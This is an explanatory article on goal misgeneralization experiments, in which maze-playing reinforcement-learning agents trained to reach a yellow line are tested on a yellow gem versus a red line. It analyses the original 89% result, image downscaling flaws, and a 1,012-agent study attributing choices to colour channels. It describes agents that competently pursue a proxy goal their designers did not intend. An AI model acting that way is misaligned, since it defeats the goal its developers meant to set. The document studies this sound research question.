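# Colour or shape: which cue maze-playing agents follow when the two are separated

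## The maze task and why its reward cannot choose between colour and shape

The colour-or-shape maze test is a small experiment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. Researchers train an agent (a program that picks actions) to find a yellow diagonal line in one maze after another. They then put the agent in mazes that contain a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and record which one it goes to. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the test first. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they report that their agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

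A cue is a visible property, such as colour, shape or position, that an agent can use to identify its target. In training, the goal was always a yellow line, so colour and shape identified the same object. In the cue-conflict test, they identify different objects. The yellow gem is the colour match because it has the training goal's colour, and the red line is the shape match because it has the goal's shape. The test is out-of-distribution, meaning that training never included a situation like it.

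The agent heads for the gem, although nothing in its training favoured either object. Understanding why training favoured neither requires a rough idea of how the agent works and what its mazes had in common.

### The agent

The agent is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the network receives such a picture as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow pixel has high numbers in the red and green channels and a low number in the blue one, so a yellow line appears in two channels, while a pure red line appears in only one.

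The network is convolutional. Its first layer slides small filters across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the values of the pixels it covers, in all three colour channels, by its weights and adds up the results. A filter with large weights on the red channel and zero weights on the others responds strongly to anything bright in the red channel, whatever its shape. A filter whose weights differ from pixel to pixel can detect a diagonal edge instead. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns. Every filter passes over the whole picture, so one that detects the line in one corner of a maze also detects it in the other corners.

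Langosco and colleagues based their agent on IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement-learning system, but left out its memory components, so the agent acts only on the current picture. The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come.

Training adjusts the weights by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent plays for a while with its present weights. For each move the algorithm then computes an advantage *A*, which says how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated, and it changes the weights so that moves with a positive advantage become more probable and moves with a negative one less so. What PPO adds to older methods is a brake. Let *r* be the new probability of a move divided by its old probability. The algorithm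 maximizes the average of

min( *r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A* )

where "clip" holds *r* between the two bounds. Langosco and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose the agent turned left with probability 0.5 and the move worked out well. The objective rises as that probability goes up to 0.6 and is flat from there on, so a single update has no incentive to go further.

All the information PPO uses about the task comes through *A*, which depends on the rewards and on the critic's estimates, and those estimates are also fitted to rewards. No part of the procedure contains a description of the goal. PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy hardly matters for the choice between colour and shape.

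### The mazes

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI released in 2019 as a benchmark. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the games, which use an algorithm to generate each level from random numbers, so the supply of levels is practically endless. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The program lays out the walls with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method from graph theory, and picks a random maze size between 3×3 and 25×25.

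The levels vary this much because agents memorize. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and the agents seemed to make good progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general. Agents trained on too few random levels also did much worse on new levels than on old ones, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of play, so memorized routes are unlikely to explain anything their agent did.

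The only change to the game for this experiment was to replace the cheese with a yellow diagonal line. The agent can move up, down, left or right. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who started from the same code, it receives a reward of +10 for reaching the line and nothing otherwise, and an episode ends when it reaches the line or after 500 steps. The layout, maze size, goal position and background texture vary from level to level, but the goal's colour and shape stay the same.

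The variety in the training mazes forces the agent to learn to find its way through mazes it has never seen, but the target looks the same in all of them. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal only if two conditions hold. Its training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and some substitute goal must coincide with the intended one in training and diverge from it later. The yellow-line mazes meet both conditions, though Langosco and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that an agent will learn the substitute goal.

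### Three goals with the same reward

The agent's goal could be described as "reach the yellow thing", "reach the line" or "reach the yellow line". Each description can serve as a reward function. $R_{colour}$ gives 10 when the agent touches a yellow object, $R_{shape}$ gives 10 when it touches a line, and $R_{both}$ gives 10 only when the object is both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, which makes shorter routes worth a little more. An agent that touches a rewarded object at step $t$ therefore scores $10 \cdot 0.999^t$.

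A training level contains a single object, and it is a yellow line. Whenever the agent touches it, all three conditions hold, and until then none of them does. So for every policy π (a policy is a rule for choosing moves) and every training level ℓ, the expected scores are equal:

$V_{colour}(π, ℓ) = V_{shape}(π, ℓ) = V_{both}(π, ℓ)$

Only the test levels separate them.

| Object the agent reaches | "Yellow thing" | "Line" | "Yellow line" |
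|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yellow gem (test) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red line (test) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The equality holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so if a programmer rewrote the reward to check for yellow instead of a line, PPO would receive the same rewards at the same steps, compute the same advantages and make the same updates. With the same random seed, the run would end with the same network, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Training for longer, or on another 100,000 levels of the same kind, would not help.

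Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a general form of this. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. They prove that training which comes within ε of the best possible average reward (unrelated to PPO's ε) can still return a policy that pursues the proxy, as long as the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε. Distinguishing levels are rare in their main case, but the yellow-line mazes have none, so the condition holds even when training is perfect (ε = 0). They propose letting an adversary pick the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, but this requires some distinguishing levels to pick from. They note that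 other assumptions are needed when there are none.

Other goals besides these three also fit the reward. An agent that reaches whatever is bright in the red channel earns full reward, provided the rest of the picture does not interfere, and so does an agent that follows the same rule for the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek base their explanation of the colour preference on this.

In the yellow-line experiment, the reward can teach an agent not to rely on position, because the line can be anywhere in the maze. An agent that always heads for the top right corner collects its reward only when the line happens to lie there or on the way, so PPO has plenty of failed episodes to learn from. In a companion experiment, Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the top right corner throughout training. When they later moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Agents trained with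 the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner still favoured the corner unless the region was quite large. When the yellow-line agent is tested, both objects are placed at random, so an agent that simply went to the nearer one would reach each about half the time.

### What fills the gap

This is called underspecification, which means that several different solutions fit the training data and reward equally well, so the data and reward don't determine which one the network learns. The term in this sense comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, who compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. They distinguish it from a more familiar problem, seen in some skin-cancer classifiers that rely on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Those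 marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so a classifier that ignored them would do worse on the training data. The maze is different because an agent that followed shape alone would do just as well in training.

If the training data push towards a bad solution, every network trained on them should show the same fault, but if the data do not determine which solution a network learns, networks trained in the same way may behave differently outside the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues tested for such differences by changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's chance elements, and found them in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. For the maze agents, the seed fixes the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. A single trained agent is therefore only one of many that the same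 training could produce, and seeing how much they vary requires many seeds. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between seeds when calculating how often a claim that one model beats another is false.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes cases where it is simply unable to. The word "goal" describes behaviour here. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require a goal represented inside the network, let alone a desire.

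Whether the yellow-line agent has misgeneralized depends on what its designer wanted, which is not part of the experiment. Running to the gem is a failure if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but correct if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. The designer would have used the reward to specify the goal, but this reward is compatible with both.

Something other than the reward must determine which cue the agent follows, since it does not choose at random. Shah and colleagues suggest two candidates, random effects such as the initial weights, and inductive bias, which is the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals whose features are simpler or better suited to that bias. A colour preference therefore has at least three possible interpretations.

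- Colour is easier for networks to learn than shape, perhaps because the pixel values contain it directly while shape has to be worked out from many pixels together.
- The preference comes from the way the image encodes colour, together with chance, so that a different seed can reverse it.
- Which cue wins depends on the particular colours and shapes on offer, a reading that leaves room for the finding of Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, that shape tended to count for more than colour in their mazes, with some shapes and colours more salient than others.

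## The first demonstration: yellow gem against red line

The colour-or-shape test exists in two versions, which use different objects. The test first appeared in June 2021 on the internet forum LessWrong. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) described an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze. ("Objective robustness failure" was the group's earlier name for goal misgeneralization.) The test mazes instead contained a yellow star, which matched the original gem's colour, and a red gem, which matched its shape. The agent "almost always" went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, but the post gives no exact rate.

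By the time Langosco and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022, they had switched to training agents with a yellow line and testing them on a choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

The 2021 agent didn't choose the gem, which matched its training object in shape, but the 2022 agent did choose the gem, which matched in colour. A general preference for gem-shaped objects therefore can't explain both results, but a general preference for yellow could. Both agents trained on a yellow object and then chose yellow over red. Neither version tests an agent that trained on a red object and then has to choose between red and yellow, so a preference for the training colour and a preference for yellow over red explain the two results equally well.

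The group wanted to test two visual cues against each other. Their other experiments with competing cues used the platform game CoinRun and the maze with its cheese fixed in one corner, and in both, a visual feature competed with a position.

### What the 89% counts

In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues report that the agent pursued the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding occasions when it had to pass through the red line to get there.

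If 102 is the number of trials left after the exclusion, the agent reached the gem in 91 of them, since no other count rounds to 89%. A standard way to express the uncertainty in such a proportion is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 91/102$ the interval runs from about 82% to 94%. An agent that went to either object with equal probability would almost never produce a result like this one. The remaining 11 trials are not necessarily trips to the red line, because some of them may be trials in which the agent got stuck.

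The interval accounts only for the random choice of test mazes, not for differences between agents trained the same way with different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues report in the conference version that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds, while a later version of the paper has "multiple" instead of "ten". Neither version gives a rate for each seed, so a reader can't tell whether the ten agents all scored close to 89% or ranged from, say, 70% to 99%.

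Kruskal's algorithm builds mazes without loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. If the red line lies on the only route to the gem, an agent heading for the gem has to run over the line first. Touching the line is then no evidence of a preference, so it makes sense that the paper excludes these trials. But it mentions no matching exclusion for mazes in which the gem lies on the only route to the line. If the first object touched decides the result, those trials count for the gem even if the agent was heading for the line.

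How much could this matter? Suppose each kind of blockage occurs in a share *b* of the mazes. Once the trials with the line in the way are gone, an agent with no preference reaches the gem first in

$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2b)}{1-b} = \frac{1}{2(1-b)}$$

of the rest. With *b* = 0.2, a made-up but not absurd value, that is 62.5% instead of 50%. To get to 89%, *b* would have to be 0.44, which means that one object would block the way to the other in almost nine mazes out of ten. That is hard to believe of mazes that go up to 25×25 squares. The rule probably inflates the figure somewhat, but it can't account for it.

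### Observation ambiguity

Langosco and colleagues sort their experiments by the kind of substitute goal the agent learns: a direction, a location, or an object that is useful only as a means to the reward. They put the yellow-line maze in a separate category, "observation ambiguity", in which several features in the picture identify the goal but no longer appear together at test. Unlike the agent in the fixed-cheese maze, which relies on something other than the cheese's appearance, the yellow-line agent relies on how its target looks, and the open question is which feature it uses.

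They explain the result by inductive bias. They write that a substitute goal can be easier to learn than the intended one because its features suit the network, or because it is "denser", meaning that it gives the agent feedback more often. Density can't explain the result here, because the yellow object and the line are the same object in training and the agent reaches both equally often. That leaves the features as the explanation. jbkjr and Langosco had already written that the agent's inductive biases determine the outcome when the training reward has no straightforward generalization.

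As it stands, attributing the agent's choice to the network's bias is closer to a label than an explanation. The experiment's only evidence that the bias favours colour is that the agent went for the colour match, which is what the bias is meant to explain. An independent measure of the bias would avoid this circularity, but the experiment doesn't include one, such as how fast the same network learns to find a target by colour alone and by shape alone.

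Langosco and colleagues call "navigating to the yellow object" a hypothesis about what the agent learned, and say that other objectives might explain the behaviour in any of their experiments. For CoinRun, they tested one alternative, that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. They report no such test for the yellow-line agent. An agent that had learned to go to whatever is most visible would also have gone to the gem if the gem was easier to see than the line.

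### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment with the original code and settings. They got the same behaviour in several training runs with different seeds, so the result isn't specific to one network. They then looked at the images the agent receives and found that the gem was easier to see than the line.

The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels, and the software shrinks it to 64×64 before the network receives it, so each remaining pixel replaces 64 original ones. In a maze of 25×25 squares, each square is then two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 random levels and found that the shrinking made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Objects that remained visible were one to four coloured pixels in size.

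This affects the test because an agent can't choose a line that is missing from its picture. If the two objects vanish independently of each other, the agent sees both in 40% of the mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. The table gives a rough estimate of the share of trials in which three imaginary agents would reach the gem first, assuming that each agent heads for a lone object when it sees one and is equally likely to reach either object first when it sees neither.

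| When it sees both objects, the agent picks | Share of trials ending at the gem |
|---|---|
| the line every time | 45% |
| either with equal probability | 65% |
| the gem every time | 85% |

An agent with no preference would thus appear to prefer colour by about two to one, and an agent with a complete preference for shape would come out close to even. But the 65% for an agent with no preference is well below 82%, the bottom of the sampling interval. Adding the one-sided exclusion rule, again with *b* = 0.2, raises that figure to about 74%, which is still too low. To reach even 82% through missing lines alone, the agent would have to pick the gem in more than nine out of ten of the mazes where it saw both. On these assumptions, the agent did favour the gem, but the 89% doesn't measure how strongly.

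The shrinking weakens the interpretation more through its effect on training. The training goal was itself a line, so the agent could not see it in roughly half of the mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search routine for those cases, such as following the left wall. In the other half, it saw a few yellow pixels. The shrinking preserved the goal's colour but little of its shape, since even one pixel can be yellow but a diagonal of two pixels is barely a shape. We would expect a network trained on such images to rely on colour. That preference would be real, but it wouldn't show that networks favour colour over shape when both are clearly visible.

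Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2021 version. It had no line, so the line's disappearances can't have produced the preference for the yellow star. The training goal and the shape match were both gems, which disappeared less often than the line. But if the star and the gem also shrank to a few pixels, the agent may have had little besides colour to tell them apart, and nobody has reported how often the star was invisible. The 2021 result is weak evidence anyway, because it was reported without a percentage.

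The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the original line, which could have biased the result in either direction. The difference may have weakened the colour match and so worked against the reported result. But the network receives colour as numbers in three channels, with no category for "yellow". If the gem's shade had higher numbers in a channel the network relied on, the gem could have excited its filters more strongly than the original goal did. The agent would then be following brightness, but its choice would look like a preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't say which shade was brighter, so the direction of this error is unknown.

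The red line had a few yellow pixels on it, which seem more likely to have drawn agents to the line than to the gem. An agent looking for yellow would sometimes have found it on the line, particularly when the shrinking kept a yellow pixel and dropped the red ones around it. Its trip to the line would then have counted as a choice of shape, although colour had caused it. The yellow pixels could instead have favoured the gem by breaking up the line, which would have made the line a worse match for the shape of the training goal.

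Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result "relatively weak", mainly because the agent often didn't see the red line. The evidence does seem relatively weak, but the behaviour appeared again in the first agent they trained in a simplified maze built to remove the original experiment's flaws.

### Was it the wrong goal?

A different kind of objection is that the agent does prefer the gem, but that this isn't a failure. Nobody told the agent whether "yellow" or "line" was the point, so on this view it can't have learned the wrong one.

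The definition of goal misgeneralization in the paper by Langosco and colleagues sets two conditions. The agent must act in a goal-directed way in the new setting, and it must get low reward there. To make the first condition precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and moves in an episode:

$$p_{agt}(τ) = \sum_R p_{agt}(τ \mid R)\, η_{agt}(R) \qquad p_{dev}(τ) = \sum_d p_{dev}(τ \mid d)\, η_{dev}(d)$$

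The left-hand formula gives the probability of the trajectory if an agent pursuing a goal produced it. It averages over possible reward functions *R*, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. The right-hand formula does the same for "devices" *d*, which are fixed rules for reacting to inputs, with no goal behind them. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first probability is larger on average. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities for artificial trajectories in a simple grid, but not for the yellow-line agent. Judging by its behaviour, that agent presumably counts as goal-directed, since it finds its way through unfamiliar mazes to one of two objects most of the time.

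The condition of low reward is hard to apply because it depends on what the reward in the test mazes is taken to be. Training gave 10 points for a yellow line, and the test mazes have no yellow line. If the reward is for yellow things, the agent earns about 8.9 points per counted trial (ignoring the small discount for longer routes) and has generalized well. If the reward is for lines, it earns at most 1.1 and has misgeneralized. If the reward is only for yellow lines, every possible agent earns nothing. Read literally, the definition would then count any agent that acts purposefully as having misgeneralized, including one that ran to the red line every time. Comparing the reward with the best that any agent could achieve would avoid this, but that best is also zero, so no agent would count as having failed.

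Under the paper's own definition, then, the experiment can't be classified until someone specifies the missing part of the reward. The paper introduces all its experiments as cases in which the agent pursues an objective different from the one it was trained for, which is too strong for the yellow-line maze. But in the caption under the picture of the maze in the conference version, Langosco and colleagues count the trip to the gem as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's job was to collect lines. The later text rewords the sentence slightly but keeps this condition, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attach it too.

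This conditional claim is the best reply to the objection, and a good one, because designers do have intentions that their rewards fail to express. In a post on its own research, DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralization as a case in which a system's abilities generalize but its goal "does not generalise as desired". A designer can want something definite even when the training reward fits several goals. Someone who wanted an agent that collects lines, and trained it on yellow ones because those were at hand, would have got an agent that runs past lines to pick up gems, and the training scores would not have revealed the problem.

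Given this reply, though, the 89% is a preference rate, not a failure rate, because a designer who wanted yellow things would have had the same complaint if the agent had gone to the red line 89% of the time. The CoinRun and fixed-cheese experiments don't have this problem, since the coin and the cheese are still there in the test levels and the agent passes them by. Rohin Shah, who later led work on goal misgeneralization, commented under jbkjr and Langosco's post that he especially liked CoinRun because it was particularly clear that the agent's abilities had carried over and its objective had not.

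An early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues draws a comparison with inverse reinforcement learning that describes the yellow-line maze better than the word "failure" does. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent and tries to infer its reward, but often can't because several rewards would explain the same behaviour. In the maze the roles are reversed, and several goals would explain the rewards the agent has received. Watching the agent in differently built environments can help with the inverse problem. The equivalent for the maze would be to change the training. adamShimi, a reader of the forum post, asked whether adding objects of the same colour but other shapes could make the agent follow shape.

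Brown and Young later asked how an agent's training determines what it will pursue in new environments, whether or not that matches the intended goal. They call this "goal generalisation".

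## Over 1,000 retrained agents: random seeds and colour channels

To avoid the flaws in the original images, Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment in a smaller, cleaner maze, where they trained 1,012 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They presented the results at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on tracing where a model's behaviour comes from. They concluded that an agent learns to detect its goal through a particular colour channel, that the choice of channel is arbitrary, and that this explains much of the apparent preference for colour or shape.

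### A smaller maze with cleaner pictures

Every maze in the new version measures 5×5 squares. Each square is about 13 pixels wide in the image the network receives, compared with two or three in the largest of the original mazes, so the image preserves an object's shape as well as its colour. The researchers also redrew the line and the gem in the eight colours produced by setting each channel to either 0 or 255. The yellow line and the yellow gem are now exactly the same yellow (RGB 255, 255, 0), and the red line no longer has yellow pixels.

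They changed the maze generator so that it leaves no dead ends. The resulting mazes have loops, so an agent can always reach one object without running over the other. In the tests, touching either object ends the episode, and the two objects give different rewards, so a script can record which object the agent chose.

Small mazes also need far less training. One run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours in the original mazes. A single processor can complete 1,012 runs in about four weeks, which would have taken more than four and a half years at the old speed.

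| Training goal | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |

Within each row of the table, the agents differ only in their random seed. After training, each agent played the same 1,000 unseen levels for each pair of objects it was tested on.

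### Measuring ability and preference

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measure an agent's ability by its mean episode length. A trained agent takes 4 steps on average to reach a goal, and an agent that moves at random takes 96. The mean can mislead when an agent gets stuck in some levels. If an agent needs 4 steps in most levels but gets stuck until the 500-step limit in a share *s* of them, its mean is 4 + 496*s*, so getting stuck in 19% of levels is enough to make its mean as high as that of an agent that moves at random. The researchers acknowledge the problem and give the example of an agent with a mean of 200 and a median of 4, but they say such cases were rare.

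The researchers measure preference as the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches a given object before the other, which they call the preference rate. Even an agent that pursues only one object won't score 100%, because it sometimes runs over the other on its way. To measure how often this happens, the researchers put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent reached the invisible object first about 20% of the time, though it couldn't have been pursuing it. This figure is plausible for such a small maze. On a four-step route, the agent crosses three squares before it arrives. If the maze has about 15 other open squares, the chance that one of those three holds the second object is about 20%.

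A preference rate of 80% therefore counts as a full preference, and by the same reasoning 20% is a full preference for the other object. If an agent aims for object A in a share *q* of the episodes and for object B in the rest, it should reach A first in

$$p = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

of them. A measured rate of 65% would then mean that the agent aimed for A three times out of four. The 89% from the original experiment is not on this scale, because accidental contacts should be rarer in larger mazes and Langosco and colleagues left some of them out of their count.

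An agent that reaches one object first in well over 80% of episodes must be steering around the other, since a full preference alone doesn't produce such a high rate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found signs of this in agents trained to find a red line on a black background. When given a red line and a green or blue one, some of these agents reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes. The researchers suggest that these agents may treat green and blue lines as walls.

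### One hundred agents and three lines

The researchers trained the first 100 agents for 10 million steps each to find a yellow line in mazes with the game's usual textured backgrounds. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents found their way easily and strongly preferred the gem. Several navigated just as well but had no preference. This confirms the original result with many more networks and with objects the agents could see properly.

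The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Most remained capable, but many now preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents became less able to reach either object.

A general preference for colour or for shape does not easily explain these results. None of the three lines is yellow, so an agent that follows colour should go to the yellow gem every time, and one that follows shape should go to the line every time. Many agents did neither, and their choice depended on the line's colour.

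The green line also shows how much an agent's choice depends on the seed. All 100 agents had the same network design, reward and amount of training, yet some capable agents ran to the line and others to the gem. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same kind of variation in other networks.

This doesn't contradict Langosco and colleagues' finding that their result held across ten seeds. They tested with a red line, and most of the new agents also agree when the line is red. The differences between the agents only become obvious when the line is green. Repeating an experiment with many seeds is therefore not enough to show that the agents have learned the same thing, because they may differ in ways that the chosen test can't detect. A study with one seed per agent can't measure the variation directly, a limitation that Brown and Young list for their later study.

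The initial weights and the training levels both change with the seed, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The initial weights seem the more likely source of the differences. Even at 96 steps per episode, the rate for an agent that moves at random, 10 million steps amount to more than 100,000 episodes, so all the agents probably met a similar mix of small mazes. But the first few hundred episodes could still push a network in one direction before the mix evens out. Training one group of agents from identical weights on different levels, and another from different weights on identical levels, would separate the two effects.

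### What each channel contains

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain these results by how the picture stores colour. Yellow is (255, 255, 0), red is (255, 0, 0) and green is (0, 255, 0), so a red or green line shares one channel with a yellow one. Because the reward is the same whichever channel the agent uses, an agent trained on a yellow line can learn to rely on red, green or both.

The consequences are easiest to see on a black background, where every channel is 0 except at objects, walls and the mouse. The table shows which objects appear in each channel.

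| Objects in the maze | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | the line | the line |
| Red line and yellow gem | both | only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | only the gem | both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | only the gem | only the gem |
| Red line and green line | only the red line | only the green line |

An agent that relies only on the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line. When it has to choose between the two, it reaches the gem first about 80% of the time, which is a full preference for colour on the researchers' scale. But the agent hasn't compared colour with shape, and the result would be the same even if it strongly preferred lines.

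An agent that relies only on the red channel sees both objects as equally bright. In that channel, the red line is identical to the yellow line from training, so the agent should choose the line if it responds to shape at all. If it heads for anything bright, it should reach each object first about half the time.

If half the agents in a group relied on the green channel and half on the red, and none paid attention to shape, their average preference rate for the gem would be (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%. The group would appear to favour colour over shape, even though no agent weighed one against the other.

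The researchers measured preference rates and episode lengths, so the claim that an agent relies on a particular channel is an inference from its choices. They don't report examining the networks' weights or blanking out one channel to see whether the agent could still find its goal. Blanking out a channel would test the claim directly, because an agent that relies only on the green channel should be unable to find the goal without it and unaffected by the loss of the red one.

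The researchers suggest that the agents that preferred a green line to the yellow gem had learned to detect the goal mainly through the green channel. This explanation is incomplete, because the line and the gem are equally bright in that channel. Some other factor must make these agents prefer the line.

Agents could be following shape. An agent that looks for a bright line in the green channel would pass by a bright gem, and so would prefer shape, at least when it can see both objects. The textured-background results are consistent with this, since many of the agents chose the green line.

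But colour alone can also break the tie. The filters in the network's first layer can have negative as well as positive weights. Suppose an agent ignores shape, multiplies an object's red and green values by two fixed weights, adds the results, and goes to the object with the higher total. Black squares score 0, so any weights that give yellow a positive total would work in training. The table shows the results for five pairs of weights.

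| Weights (red, green) | Yellow | Red | Green | Red line or yellow gem? | Green line or yellow gem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 255 | 255 | 0 | tie | gem |
| 0, 1 | 255 | 0 | 255 | gem | tie |
| 1, 1 | 510 | 255 | 255 | gem | gem |
| 2, −1 | 255 | 510 | −255 | red line | gem |
| −1, 2 | 255 | −255 | 510 | gem | green line |

An agent with the weights −1 and 2 goes to the yellow gem when the alternative is a red line, and to the green line when the alternative is a yellow gem. It would appear to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, though its rule doesn't use shape. The real networks are far more complicated, but the table shows that an agent can choose the shape match without using shape.

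Offering agents a choice between a green line and the original yellow line, which has the same shape, would help to tell the two accounts apart. An agent that looks for bright lines in the green channel should be indifferent between them, while an agent with weights like −1 and 2 should prefer the green line, even though its training rewarded the yellow one.

All of this depends on yellow sharing its two channels with other colours in the test. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, blue and green each occupy a separate channel, so a red goal and a green object share none.

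### The background as a hidden influence

With the textured backgrounds, far more agents preferred the green line to the gem than preferred the red line to the gem, although the two colours should produce mirror-image results if the channels are interchangeable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures caused the difference. They plotted the red, green and blue values of the game's background images and found that these are skewed towards certain colours, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another.

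A made-up brown background with RGB values (150, 100, 60) shows how this might work. A yellow line, the training goal, is 105 brighter than this background in the red channel and 155 brighter in the green channel, so more agents might come to rely on the stronger green signal. In the green channel, a green line looks the same as the yellow one, while a red line is 100 darker than the background. Agents trained against this background would therefore tend to respond to green lines and ignore red ones, as many of the real agents did. An agent could also learn to find the yellow line in the blue channel, where it is 60 darker than the background.

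To test their suspicion, the researchers trained and tested 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines now looked much more alike. They also trained 100 agents to find a yellow line on grey. Yellow stands out equally in the red and green channels on a medium grey, so red and green lines should again give similar results, and the asymmetry did disappear. Both backgrounds gave the predicted result, which is fairly good evidence that the textures caused the asymmetry.

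The researchers report that many more agents lost ability in the tests when the background was grey, but they don't explain why. On black, a line of the wrong colour is invisible in the channels it doesn't use, but on grey it leaves a dark mark there. Perhaps these agents had never met such a mark in training and responded to it erratically.

The floor textures in these mazes also helped determine how many agents appeared to follow shape, even though a comparison of colour with shape isn't meant to test the background.

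### Testing the channel explanation

In one of 14 tests, the agents trained on black backgrounds had to choose between a red line and a green line, which differ in colour but not in shape. According to the channel explanation, this choice should show which channel an agent relies on. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which the researchers take as a sign that these agents had learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred the red line lost some of their ability in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers guess that the colours of the walls or the mouse are responsible.

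They then checked whether this choice predicts the one between the yellow gem and the red line. If an agent prefers green lines to red ones because it relies on the green channel, the red line should be invisible to it and it should go to the gem. A linear regression across the 100 agents gave an $R^2$ of 0.56, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variation left over after the prediction}}{\text{total variation between agents}}$$

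so the preference for green over red accounts for 56% of the differences in how strongly the agents preferred the gem. The corresponding correlation is about 0.75.

The result supports the channel explanation, because the two preferences would have no obvious reason to be related if the agents had simply learned to prefer yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship, though. Chance in the test levels can't explain the remaining 44%. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the standard error of a preference rate is at most $\sqrt{0.5 \cdot 0.5 / 1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, and the rates of different agents differ by tens of points.

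Part of the remainder may come from fitting a straight line to a relationship that isn't linear. Suppose again that agents ignore shape. Agents that rely on red should choose the green line 20% of the time and the gem 50% of the time, and those that rely on green should choose each 80% of the time. Agents that use both channels equally should choose the green line 50% of the time but the gem 80% of the time, because the gem is bright in both channels and the red line is bright in only one. These three points don't lie on a line. If some of the agents that rely on red also respond to shape, they will choose the gem less than 50% of the time and the points will scatter further. An $R^2$ well below 1 is therefore compatible with the channel explanation.

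A more serious weakness of the regression is that the red line appears in both tests. An agent that avoids red lines for an unrelated reason, such as their resemblance to part of a wall, will choose the green line in one test and the gem in the other. That would produce a correlation even if how the agent detects the goal played no part. The choice between the green line and the yellow gem would be a useful second check, since agents that prefer green lines to red ones should be less inclined to choose the gem there. The researchers had the data for this check but report only the one regression.

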